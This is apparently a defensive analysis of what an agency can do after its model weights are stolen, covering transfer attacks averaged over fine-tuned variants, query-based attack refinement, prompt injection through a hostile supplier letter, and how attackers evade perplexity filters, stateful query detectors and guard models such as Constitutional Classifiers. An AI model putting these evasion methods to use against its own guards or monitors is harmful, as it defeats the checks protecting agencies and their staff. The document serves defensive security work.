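If a developer discovers that someone has stolen the weights an agency is using, the agency must either keep running a model that an enemy can study or give up a tool that its staff rely on. It could tighten the filters while it waits for a replacement, but the replacement must go through many of the same steps as the original.

The ordinary timetable for replacing a model is slow for an emergency. Even if a suitable replacement is ready on the day the theft is discovered, the stolen version would stay in use for 72 to 92 days if the new model takes 42 to 62 days to reach the government cloud, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 did, and the agency then tests it for 30 days. A classified network could take longer, because staff must bring the new weights across the air gap and find enough hardware to test them while the old model is still running.

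How much of the approval the agency has to repeat depends on the change and on the official responsible for the ATO. A lightly fine-tuned replacement should be easier to approve than a new base model because it differs less from the old model, but for the same reason, more of the thief's attacks are likely to work on it.

The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products is the closest public precedent, but it followed a contract dispute, not the theft of a model. Anthropic had refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. In late August 2026, a federal judge called the designation and the actions against the company "illegal and baseless". The episode shows that the department can order a model's removal quickly, but the wait for ChatGPT Mil and Grok suggests that approving a substitute is harder.

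An agency would do better to approve a second model before it needs one. If someone steals one developer's weights, users could then switch to another developer's model without waiting for a new approval, as long as that model is cleared for the same data and has enough computing capacity. GenAI.mil now offers models from three developers, and officials say they want to avoid depending on a single vendor. The Pentagon also signed agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

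Even then, switching models would take work. Edwards reports more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil. Instructions that work well on one model can fail on another, so the people who built important agents would have to retest them. The Barrier Removal Board might waive some formal steps, but somebody would still have to check that the new model does the job and resists the attacks that prompted the change.

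## Can an attacker allow for changes they have not seen?

A thief who holds one old checkpoint can fine-tune it in many different ways and search for inputs that work on all the resulting models, hoping that the agency's system will respond the same way. If the thief can also query that system, they can use its answers to correct wrong guesses about how it was changed. The two approaches call for different defences because the first needs no contact with the agency's system.

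### Averaging over home-made variants

An ordinary attack searches for an input $x$ with a low loss $L(M,x)$ on one model $M$, where a low loss here means that the model does what the attacker wants. A more cautious attacker looks for a low average loss over a range of models:

$$\min_x\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim D}\big[L(M,x)\big]\ \approx\ \min_x\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(M_i,x).$$

$D$ is the attacker's guess at the models the developer might have produced, and $M_1,\dots,M_N$ are variants the attacker has made to represent $D$. An input that exploits a quirk of $M_1$ works badly on the other variants, so its average score across the variants is low. The search therefore favours inputs that exploit something all the variants share.

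The linear filter from earlier gives an idea of how much this can help. Suppose each variant's weights are the sum of a shared part and a part unique to that variant, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. A push built on one variant then has a cosine of 0.5 with any other variant's weights, so the attacker must push twice as far as someone who holds the target's weights. If the attacker averages ten variants, their unique parts mostly average out, the cosine rises to 0.67, and the attacker must push only 1.48 times as far. Even with unlimited variants, the attacker must push more than 1.41 times as far, because the target has a unique part of its own.

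In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tried this on image classifiers. They gave a trained classifier a few more passes through the data in unusually large training steps, saving its weights four times per pass. They built attacks using the saved copies in turn and tested them on eight separately trained classifiers, counting any wrong label as a success. Against another classifier of the same design, ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 45.3% with the original model to 95.4% with the saved copies. Against Inception v3, which has a different design, it rose from 5.3% to 25.3%.

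The variants have to differ in realistic ways. When Gubri and colleagues added random noise to the original weights, the success rates were only 60.6% and 6.6%. They also added the differences between saved copies of one network to the averaged weights of another, independently trained network. Attacks built on the result did 8.6 percentage points better, on average, than attacks built with random differences. So separate networks seem to vary in partly similar ways during training, and an attacker could learn something about that variation from public models.

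They attribute the gains to the loss surfaces of surrogate and target having similar shapes but not quite lining up, which favours attacks in flat regions. The average of the saved weights did sit in a much flatter region. Moving it 100 units in a random direction raised its loss on ordinary pictures by 0.40, compared with 6.67 for the original model. Attacks built using the averaged model alone reached 84.9% on ResNet-50, so flatness may explain much of the gain, though the full set of copies did better.

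None of these targets was derived from the surrogate, which should make attacking them harder than the thief's task. It was easier in another way, because all the models sorted the same kind of pictures into the same categories, whereas the agency's system may have learned from documents the thief has never seen.

### Fingerprints that tolerate fine-tuning

Ownership fingerprints are a closer match, because the developer of a language model wants them to work on fine-tuned descendants it hasn't seen. In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless text that makes Llama-2-7B and its descendants give a response chosen in advance. They averaged over models, as in the formula above, and over chat templates, the fixed formatting that software puts around a user's text before the model reads it.

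Their best combination used the base model, a heavily pruned copy of it and two templates. They added the same combination to ProFlingo, the older fingerprinting method. The table shows how often each kind of fingerprint worked on descendants that the search had not used. The DPO model is a variant trained on people's preferences between answers.

| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | SRAF, base model only | SRAF, best combination | ProFlingo, base model only | ProFlingo, best combination |
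|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 14% | 56% | 52% | 84% |
| WizardMath | 30% | 58% | 42% | 76% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 8% | 60% | 28% | 72% |
| DPO | 34% | 82% | 28% | 82% |
| Llama-2-Finance | 2% | 16% | 24% | 48% |
| CodeLLaMA | 0% | 12% | 20% | 44% |
| Llemma | 2% | 4% | 14% | 28% |

The gains are large for the first four models and smaller for the last three. The same approach worked on newer model families. For example, success rose from 18% to 62% on a programming variant of Qwen2.5-14B and from 22% to 68% on a mathematics variant.

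Even when the search used only the base model, using several templates raised success on the DPO model from 34% to 54%, averaged over different choices of templates. This is probably because a fingerprint that works under several formats can't depend much on the model's exact internal values under any one of them. An attacker might therefore be able to make an attack somewhat more tolerant of fine-tuning without fine-tuning any models.

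A less similar variant can be more useful to an attacker than a near copy of the base model. WizardMath's weights are almost identical to the base model's, and fingerprints built on those two models worked on under 10% of attempts, on average, across the fine-tuned models. When the pruned copy replaced WizardMath, the average was about 22%, although the pruned copy's weight similarity to the base model was only about 0.6. Averaging a model with a near copy adds little because the two share most of their quirks. *SRAF* offers no formal explanation for the pruned model's advantage, but *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like it. According to its analysis, surrogates should be both strong and diverse, but an attacker has to trade one quality against the other.

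Fingerprints differ from jailbreaks in that the model has no reason to refuse them, but averaging over related models has helped in attacks too. Tan and colleagues used sibling variants in their improved jailbreak search. Schaeffer and colleagues built image jailbreaks on eight similar models, and these carried over well to other models unless the target's training stages differed from theirs.

### Random differences and systematic shifts

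Averaging removes only some of the differences between the thief's models and the agency's. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the attacker's $N$ variants, $v$ the agency's model and $\mu$ the average that the attacker would reach with unlimited variants. If the variants are independent, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar w-v\rVert^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\lVert \mu-v\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance of one variant from $\mu$. The first term comes from random differences, such as the order of the training examples, and shrinks as the attacker makes more variants. The second is the distance between the agency's model and the centre of the attacker's guesses, and more guesses of the same kind don't reduce it.

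In the linear example, with shared and private parts of length 1, the error is 2 for one variant and 1.1 for ten. In both cases, 1 of this error comes from the target's own private part. If the agency's private documents add a shift of length 2 in a direction that none of the attacker's variants share, the error rises to 6 for one variant and 5.1 for ten. Averaging ten variants therefore removes 45% of the error without the shift and 15% with it.

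This is a simplification, because a difference between two models matters only if it affects the features that the attack uses. But the results for the finance model in *SRAF* fit it well. A fingerprint built on the base model alone worked on the finance model 2% of the time. Including the finance model in the search raised this to 94%, but success on CodeLLaMA was still only 4%. A search that included CodeLLaMA reached 80% there but did poorly on the finance model. The two models had moved away from the base model in different directions, so allowing for one change helped little with the other.

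The finance model's weights had barely changed, so even a small change can defeat a search, but it is little obstacle if the search allows for the direction of the change.

The second term isn't the same for every attacker, though, because whether a shift is systematic depends on what the attacker has thought to vary. ProFlingo's best combination worked on 48% of attempts on the finance model, even though the search didn't use that model, so a better method can find features that the fine-tuning left unchanged. Gubri and colleagues raised success against Inception v3 from 25.3% to 45.4% by combining their method with two others, one of which varies the input pictures.

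### Fine-tuning that the attacker cannot imitate

If this analysis is right, fine-tuning protects best when it changes the features that attacks rely on in a way the thief can't reproduce. A new random seed, a different learning rate or a reshuffled dataset doesn't meet the second condition, because the thief can make as many such variants as their computing power allows. Training on a public dataset also fails it once the thief guesses which dataset the agency used.

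Private documents are harder for an attacker to imitate, but training on them may not meet the first condition, because a model that has learned to summarize procurement files may refuse harmful requests in the same way as before. For example, the mathematics variant of Llama-2-7B gave little protection against the improved attack by Tan and colleagues.

An agency would probably do better to train its model directly on the behaviour it wants to protect, using examples that it keeps private. For instance, if the main worry is hostile instructions hidden in documents, it could train the model to ignore such instructions in the kinds of document it uses. The thief could still write imitation documents, and for a common type such as an invoice these might be close enough. The developer should also be careful about releasing a public model trained on the same examples, since the thief could use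 it as *SRAF* used the finance model. A thief who steals several versions has real examples of how the developer changes its models, and so has to guess less.

The defender can also prepare for unseen attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their image classifier on only 4 of the 264 attacks in their test. Its accuracy was 92% against those four and only three points lower against the most effective of the 264, so most of the protection extended to attacks not used in training. They did not try attacks built on a model from which the classifier was derived. A developer could try these using its old checkpoints, and could include attacks that average over many variants.

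### Correcting with queries

A thief who can query the agency's system can learn something about the systematic shift from every answer, so they don't have to guess it. A simple way to use these answers is the hybrid attack by Suya and colleagues, which starts its queries from inputs that failed to transfer.

The savings were much larger on two easier tasks than on ImageNet, because on those tasks over 60% of the candidates (inputs built on local models) worked directly and the rest were better starting points. The table gives results for one of the two search methods against ordinarily trained targets.

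| Task | Success, search alone | Success, hybrid | Queries per success, search alone | Queries per success, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |

Attacks that transferred directly account for only part of the saving. For digits where the attack did not transfer directly, the average number of queries still fell from 3,248 to 770.

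Suya and colleagues also tried to use the target's answers to improve the local models. For digits, the share of candidates that worked directly rose from 60.6% to 74.7% with one search method and 76.9% with the other. For the small photographs, it fell from 65.6% to 19.7% and 40.7% respectively. They suspect that the queries were too similar to one another to be good training examples. Learning the shift from a target's answers is not straightforward, at least with this method.

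An attack can be easier than its average query count suggests if the attacker doesn't care which input succeeds. With one search method on ImageNet, the easiest tenth of the pictures took about 1,500 queries each, compared with an overall average of nearly 15,000. An attacker can partly predict which inputs will be easy by testing them on local models. Against an adversarially trained photograph classifier, finding ten successes among 1,000 pictures took about 20 queries when the pictures were tried in order of how quickly the attack fooled the local models, and about 101 in random order. A thief with a thousand possible documents to send could rank them in a similar way offline before sending any.

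### Repeated attempts

Feedback also lets an attacker try again after a failure and stop after a success. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.2$ and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. An unreliable attack can therefore be a serious threat if the attacker has a few tries. On average, the first success comes on the fifth attempt.

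As with a stock of prepared attacks, this holds only if the attempts are independent. Changing the wording between attempts may make them more independent, and so may the randomness in many language models' answers.

The formula also shows why a limit on attempts works best alongside a more robust model. Cutting the limit from ten attempts to three reduces the chance of at least one success from 89% to 49%, which is still high. If better training also reduces $p$ from 20% to 2%, the chance over three attempts is about 6%.

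### Rate limits, accounts and related queries

Rate limits have more effect on long searches. The lower of the two hybrid averages on ImageNet is 14,430 queries. If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, a search of that length would take about 144 days with one account, but about three days with 50. The effect of a rate limit therefore depends on how well the provider checks who can open an account.

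*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a defence that forced attackers to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model through its answers. On a public service that accepts any email address, creating 65 accounts may be only a nuisance. If every account belongs to a vetted employee, the attacker would have to recruit or compromise dozens of people. Vetting does less against an attack that needs only a few tries, because one compromised account could be enough.

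Defenders can also look for the search itself, because refining one input takes many closely similar queries, which ordinary users rarely send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries and checking it for such sequences. Attackers could evade this by switching accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested that detector against attackers who kept going after detection, and 78% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded.

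Blacklight compares each query with recent queries from all accounts, so an attacker can't avoid detection by switching accounts. It computes short codes, or hashes, from overlapping pieces of an image and keeps a small set of them as the image's fingerprint. A slightly altered image produces mostly the same codes. If a new query shares enough codes with an earlier one, Blacklight rejects it.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, Li (2023) tested the Blacklight detector against eight attacks on four image tasks. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after 2 to 8 queries, though one slower attack made 18 to 42 queries before it was detected. When Blacklight also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, six of the eight succeeded at least 93% of the time on ImageNet. A first version for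 text classifiers also stopped all three attacks Li tried. However, later work, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), reports that attackers who know how such detectors work can often evade them.

Honest users sometimes send similar inputs. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures, 1.74% of video frames and 0.49% of harmless texts. If each of the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil sent one query a day, a 0.49% error rate would mean about 8,300 wrongly rejected queries daily. The number could be higher, since office workers often submit successive drafts of one document or forms that differ only in a name and a date. An agency could instead send flagged queries to a reviewer, but the attacker would get answers until someone intervened.

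Query detection also misses an attack that works the first time, because it has no earlier attempts to compare. Against a hybrid attack, it should stop most of the refinement and leave the attacker with the candidates that transfer directly. In the experiments by Suya and colleagues, those candidates would cover 3.4% of the ImageNet pictures but more than 60% of the digits and small photographs. Detection therefore helps less as the thief's offline search improves.

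### Networks that outsiders cannot query

A closed network almost entirely prevents an attacker from using queries to correct an attack. The attacker can still average over variants they make themselves, since this requires only the stolen weights. An agency on a closed network should therefore worry more about attacks that tolerate a wide range of changes than about attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

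The thief might query a related system instead. If the agency's model is a fine-tuned copy of a commercial one, the public service's answers can show how the developer has changed the model since the theft. The thief could use those answers to correct for the developer's updates, and would then have to guess only the agency's own changes. This gives the agency another reason to make sure its own changes disrupt attacks.

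Some closed systems also reveal their outputs indirectly. Suppose an agency uses its model to screen applications from the public. Applicants don't see the model's output, but they learn whether their application went through, and someone who submits several can compare the results. This feedback is slow and noisy, and human reviewers may make some of the decisions. It would be useless for a search that needs thousands of queries, but it could be enough for an attacker who expects to succeed within ten. The agency would need to limit and compare submissions as carefully as it would queries to a public service.

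## What do system prompts, filters and guard models add when the weights are unchanged?

If the deployed model is identical to the stolen checkpoint, the thief doesn't need attacks that transfer between models. Tan and colleagues ran their improved jailbreak search on eight open chat models, and the resulting jailbreaks worked on those same models for 82% to 100% of the harmful requests. An agency whose deployed model matches the stolen one depends entirely on the software around the model for protection.

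### One request, five layers

Suppose a supplier sends the agency a letter with a hostile instruction hidden in it, and an employee asks the system to summarize and file the letter.

| Layer | What it does | What the thief knows |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Puts the agency's standing instructions ahead of the request and the letter | Perhaps the developer's default wording, but probably not the agency's |
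| Input filter | Blocks text that looks hostile or unnatural | Little, unless the filter is public or was stolen too |
| Model | Processes all the text, then writes an answer or requests an action | Everything, including the internal activations |
| Output check | Blocks forbidden content in the answer | Little about the check, but the thief can produce likely answers offline |
| Action limits | Control what the system may send, change or delete | Perhaps the general policy, but not the exact permissions |

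Which layers help depends on what the thief wants. If the hidden instruction is to email a file to an outside address, a rule that blocks outside email stops it whatever the model writes. If the instruction is to leave an awkward clause out of a contract summary, the system takes no unusual action and the output check receives an ordinary-looking summary.

The agency also can't assume its system prompt will stay secret. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who recovers a chatbot's system prompt by querying it. A closed network makes this harder, though an insider could copy the text.

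### How much a system prompt disrupts an attack

A language model's response to a text depends on what comes before it. When the thief tests a hostile letter offline, the letter follows the thief's guess at the agency's instructions. The real instructions produce different activations even though the weights are the same, so an attack that depends on exact activation values may fail.

Ownership fingerprints give some idea of how often this happens. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searched for improbable strings of tokens that draw a fixed response from a model and its descendants. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains almost nothing like these strings, so fine-tuning should leave the responses mostly unchanged. Like *SRAF*, the method can search across several variants of the model and several system prompts at once. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) call the method RoFL in *Are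 Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

Tsai and colleagues built fingerprints on Llama-2-7B and tested them under five chat templates, some of which include a short general instruction. The table compares their method with an ordinary GCG search:

| Template | GCG, unchanged model | RAFP, unchanged model | GCG, fine-tuned model | RAFP, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
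| Vicuna | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Alpaca | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Zero-shot | 60% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Changing the template alone cut the success of the GCG fingerprints by as much as 80 points, while fine-tuning cut it by at most 30 under any one template. The success of the RAFP fingerprints fell much less, including on the three templates that the RAFP search had not used (Alpaca, zero-shot and ChatGPT). Each figure probably comes from only ten fingerprints, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

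Results were worse on nine descendants of Llama-2-7B that other developers published, each with its recommended template. RAFP fingerprints worked 60% of the time on average. A version built on the base model alone averaged 18%, although it worked at least 94% of the time on models that Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. The published models differed in both training and template, so these figures don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the template.

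Longer or stranger system prompts can interfere more with fingerprints. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested several kinds of fingerprint under two leaked GPT-5 system prompts and two designed to be disruptive. Most of the competing fingerprints failed under the disruptive prompts. The paper's own method survived all four, but it trains a statistical pattern into the model's answers, which a thief can't do to a model that someone else is running. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that documents the system retrieves can also interfere with a fingerprint by changing the context.

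Small changes to the attack text can also weaken an attack. *EverTracer* (2025) randomly deleted 5% or 10% of the characters in fingerprint prompts and found those from ProFlingo especially fragile. An agency that scans paper letters might get some of this protection when the scanner misreads a few characters.

Jailbreaks seem to tolerate changes in context better than fingerprints do. When Tan and colleagues added a safety reminder to the system prompt of their fine-tuned models, the average success rate fell only from 76% to 70%. Adding examples of refusals had almost the same effect. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where each method cut success by about 20 points. A jailbreak has more room for error because any sufficiently harmful answer counts as success, while a fingerprint has to produce one particular response. The agency's private instructions may therefore break a fragile attack,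 but they are weak protection against a thief who has allowed for different contexts.

### Filters for unnatural text

Text from a GCG search often looks like gibberish, which makes it easy to filter. Filters usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Tsai and colleagues set a threshold that rejected all their standard fingerprints but also 5% of 1,000 ordinary prompts, which would be a nuisance in an office. Nasery and colleagues report that a perplexity filter stopped every RoFL and ProFlingo fingerprint with minimal loss of usefulness.

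However, the same kind of perplexity filter stopped none of the jailbreaks from Tan and colleagues' improved search, on any of the eight model families. Those prompts read as fairly natural language. The filter takes little compute and is worth having against crude attacks, but an agency also needs a guard model that responds to what the text means.

### Getting past a guard and working on the model

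An attack on a guarded system has to pass the guard and also work on the model. If 30% of the thief's inputs do each, and the two outcomes are independent, 9% do both. More generally, if a share $p$ pass the guard and a share $q$ work on the model, the share that do both is

$$pq+\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With $p=q=0.3$, this comes to $0.09+0.21\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 raises the figure from 9% to 19.5%, and a perfect correlation raises it to 30%.

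A guard that shares a base model or training data with the model it protects is likely to miss some of the same attacks. For example, if neither has learned to recognize a hostile request in a rare language, a letter containing one could get past both. The correlation can also be negative. Changes that make text effective against the model might make the guard more likely to flag it, in which case fewer than 9% would get past both.

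The 9% is too optimistic for the agency in any case, because the thief doesn't have to send inputs at random. With the exact weights, the thief can test every input offline and discard the 70% that fail on the model. If the outcomes are independent, 30% of the remaining inputs pass the guard. If the correlation is 0.5, 65% do. The guard is then the only one of these two obstacles that the thief hasn't already dealt with, so what the thief knows about it matters a great deal:

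- **A stolen guard.** The thief can test inputs against both models and send only those that pass both. The guard makes the search harder but adds little uncertainty once the search is finished, apart from any difference in context or settings. Public guards carry the same risk. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes an open-weights guard that anyone can download.
- **A guard derived from the same base.** The thief doesn't have the guard but does have a relative of it. Attacks may carry over between relatives, as they do between a base model and its variants, although the guard has learned a different task.
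- **A guard trained separately.** A different base, different training data and preferably a different developer should reduce the correlation. They don't guarantee independence, since both models may have learned from much the same public text.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard partly avoids the danger of public guards. According to *Exstill* (2026), its weights are public, but it applies a policy that the operator supplies in its prompt. An agency could keep that policy private, though a thief could still study how the guard tends to apply similar policies.

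*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether guards tend to make the same errors. The study compared two separate guard models with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations. All three were trained on the same kind of data. The two guard models' scores correlated more strongly with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger guard's. Combining the probe with the larger guard also stopped more attacks than combining the two guard models. This suggests that adding a different kind of guard can help more than adding a second guard of the same kind.

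If an agency's model weights have been stolen, though, the thief can compute the activations the probe reads and lacks only the probe's own small set of weights. A developer that stores the probe with the model could lose both in the same theft.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of guards in practical use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards fine-tuned on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. One guard checks the input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through.

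The team first built a prototype to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards of up to $15,000 for breaking it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total looking for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all questions in a subject. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype was too strict for ordinary use, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

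On a sample of prompts from this exercise, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's own safety training alone. Adding the input guard cut this to 2%, and adding the output guard as well cut it to 0.5%, so the output guard stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input guard. Both guards were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected, so even closely related guards can add a lot. But these attackers had no access to the weights, and a thief with the weights might find more inputs that exploit weaknesses the guards and the model share.

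A more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, used guards fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* later acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak for the earlier system.

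The successor by Cunningham and colleagues judges each answer together with the request that led to it. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger guard, which helps make the final decision. The table compares this production system with two intermediate designs and an earlier one that used separate input and output guards. Here, a serious weakness means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

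| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two guards in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger guard | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Exstill* cites an Anthropic estimate that the new guard uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0.

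The improvement in security is less certain. At the earliest design's rate, we would expect 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attempts also varied in skill. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-guard system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

None of these tests closely matches the theft scenario. The testers could query the guarded system and learn from its refusals, which the thief may be unable to do, but they didn't have the model's weights. The guards were also built to stop people from extracting weapons information. There is no particular reason to expect them to block a letter that makes the model omit a contract clause, so an agency would need a guard trained on its own risks.

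An agency might also see more false alarms than the table shows. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. The guard could wrongly block questions every day at a military laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons.

### Limits on actions

Limits on actions can protect the agency even after an attack has taken control of the model's answer. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate outside the model that checks each action before it happens. In its default setting, the gate stopped 98.9% of test attacks and blocked no legitimate actions. The strictest setting stopped all the attacks but blocked 36% of legitimate actions.

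Part of the gate is a model that judges each action without access to the conversation or document that led to it, so the text of a hostile letter can't influence it directly. But without that context, the gate can't always determine whether an ambiguous action makes sense, and all three attacks that succeeded in the default setting involved such actions. A fixed rule, such as a ban on sending files outside the agency, doesn't require this judgement and gives the thief no model to search for weaknesses.

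Checks on actions have to run in time to prevent harm. *Exstill* explains that OpenAI sometimes runs one of its safety models separately from the main one so that users don't have to wait. That may be enough to identify a user who keeps making harmful requests, but the result could come too late to stop an email from being sent.

### PGP-Guard

PGP-Guard, a defence that Tan and colleagues designed for fine-tuned models, works differently from a filter. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly rearranges the base model's weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. In a simple two-layer part of the network, with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and an added constant $b_1$, the new values are

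$$W_1'=PW_1,\qquad b_1'=Pb_1,\qquad W_2'=W_2P^\top.$$

The matrix $P$ shuffles the neurons, and $P^\top$ reverses the shuffle in the next layer. The defence also multiplies some attention weights by random amounts and divides the paired weights by the same amounts. The developer then fine-tunes the altered model and keeps the changes secret.

PGP-Guard reduced the improved attack's average success rate from 76% of requests to 26%, with a range of 16% to 34% across the eight model families. The next best defence tested, which retrains the model's internal features to disrupt harmful answers, left the rate at 59%. PGP-Guard had little effect on ordinary use. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 29.3%, compared with 28.3% after normal fine-tuning. The share of valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming task and from 100% to 96.1% on another.

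The defence can't help an agency that runs the stolen model without further training. The rearranged model gives the same answer as the original for every input, so an attack that works on the original also works on the rearranged model.

It is also unclear why the method works so well after fine-tuning. Standard training treats a neuron the same way wherever it sits in a layer, so training a shuffled model should produce a shuffled copy of the normal result, with the same answers apart from rounding errors. The scaling could matter more, because it changes how strongly each training step affects different parts of the model. Testing the shuffle and the scaling separately would show which one provides the protection, and an agency should see that result before relying on the defence.

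### Replacing a guard and replacing a model

Anthropic's guards should be quick to update, like the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week. Sharma and colleagues can revise the constitution in plain language, generate new examples and train again. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives an idea of the computing involved. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, fitting a small probe was enough to adapt a safety classifier to a change in its traffic. The other 21 needed fine-tuning, which ran on a single GPU. Collecting the activations from three classifiers took about an hour and a half.

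By comparison, the earlier estimate for replacing a model in a government cloud was 72 to 92 days. An agency adding a guard would still have to test it and might need official approval, and none of these studies measured how long that takes. But the agency can keep using the model its staff have already tested. A filter that compares a leaked model with its replacement, however, can't run until the replacement is ready.

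Noticing that a guard needs replacing could take longer than training a new one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a method that monitors a guard's traffic for changes. The method raised an alarm after 91.5% of the changes and gave false alarms in 5.6% of the control runs. It might detect a wave of new attacks, but a single hostile letter wouldn't noticeably change an agency's traffic. If the developer discovers the theft, the agency can replace the guard without waiting for an alarm.

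The choice of replacement guard matters most when the thief has the old guard as well as the model. A new guard fine-tuned from the same base on nearly the same examples could miss many of the same attacks, so the agency should choose one with a different base and different training data.

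## Can a leaked model be replaced by a version that resists attacks made on it?

A developer who discovers that someone has stolen a model could replace it with a version that does the same job but resists attacks built on the stolen one. For image classifiers, this can work for several leaks in a row, although most of the protection comes from a filter that runs alongside the replacement. No published system seems to do this for large language models.

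### Retraining on the same data

The simplest replacement is the same model retrained with a different random seed or with the training examples in a different order. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, argue that this gives little protection, because models trained on the same data tend to have similar boundaries between categories. Retraining a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, makes no difference, because a given dataset has only one best boundary and training finds it whatever the seed.

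Deep networks vary more than that from run to run. But when Chang and colleagues pretrained small language models again on the same data, about 61% of the prompts that had reliably jailbroken the original models still worked reliably. A developer whose model has just leaked would want far fewer of them to keep working.

Switching to a new architecture is another option, but Ding and colleagues point out that few architectures do well on any difficult task, and attacks won't necessarily transfer less between them. New training data would be a more thorough change, but it can be very slow to collect. The set of skin cancer photographs they used took 20 years to assemble.

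### Adding hidden data

Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo that makes each version different on purpose, using the original training data and some extra pictures that have nothing to do with the task. It works as follows:

1. For each label, the developer chooses a group of unrelated pictures and adds them to the training data under that label. One version of an object classifier might learn that some stop signs count as cats, for example. The developer keeps these extra pictures, the hidden data, secret.
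2. The developer trains the model from scratch on the real and hidden data together. It learns the normal task and also the arbitrary associations, which shift its boundaries slightly.
3. When this version leaks, the developer withdraws it and deploys another one with different hidden data. The new version runs with a filter that looks for attacks built on the leaked one.

In the experiments, the hidden data were faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. Numbers from one small region produce similar faces, so each region provides a separate group of faces. The average accuracy of Neo's versions was within one percentage point of the normal model's on all four tasks.

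A model trained this way could learn the hidden pictures separately from the real ones. An attacker could then work only with the features of real pictures, which the hidden data would barely have changed. Neo therefore adds a term to the training objective that pushes real and hidden pictures with the same label towards similar internal features.

### Detecting attacks that fit the leaked version too well

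An attack search usually keeps adjusting the input until the leaked version is almost certain of the wrong label. The new version may give the same wrong label, but typically with less confidence, because its boundaries are in slightly different places. Neo's filter measures this difference. If $F_1,\dots,F_i$ are the leaked versions and $y$ is the label that the new version $F_{i+1}$ gives to an input $x$, the filter calculates

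$$\Delta_{\max}(x)=\max_{j=1,\dots,i}\big[\ell(F_{i+1}(x),y)-\ell(F_j(x),y)\big].$$

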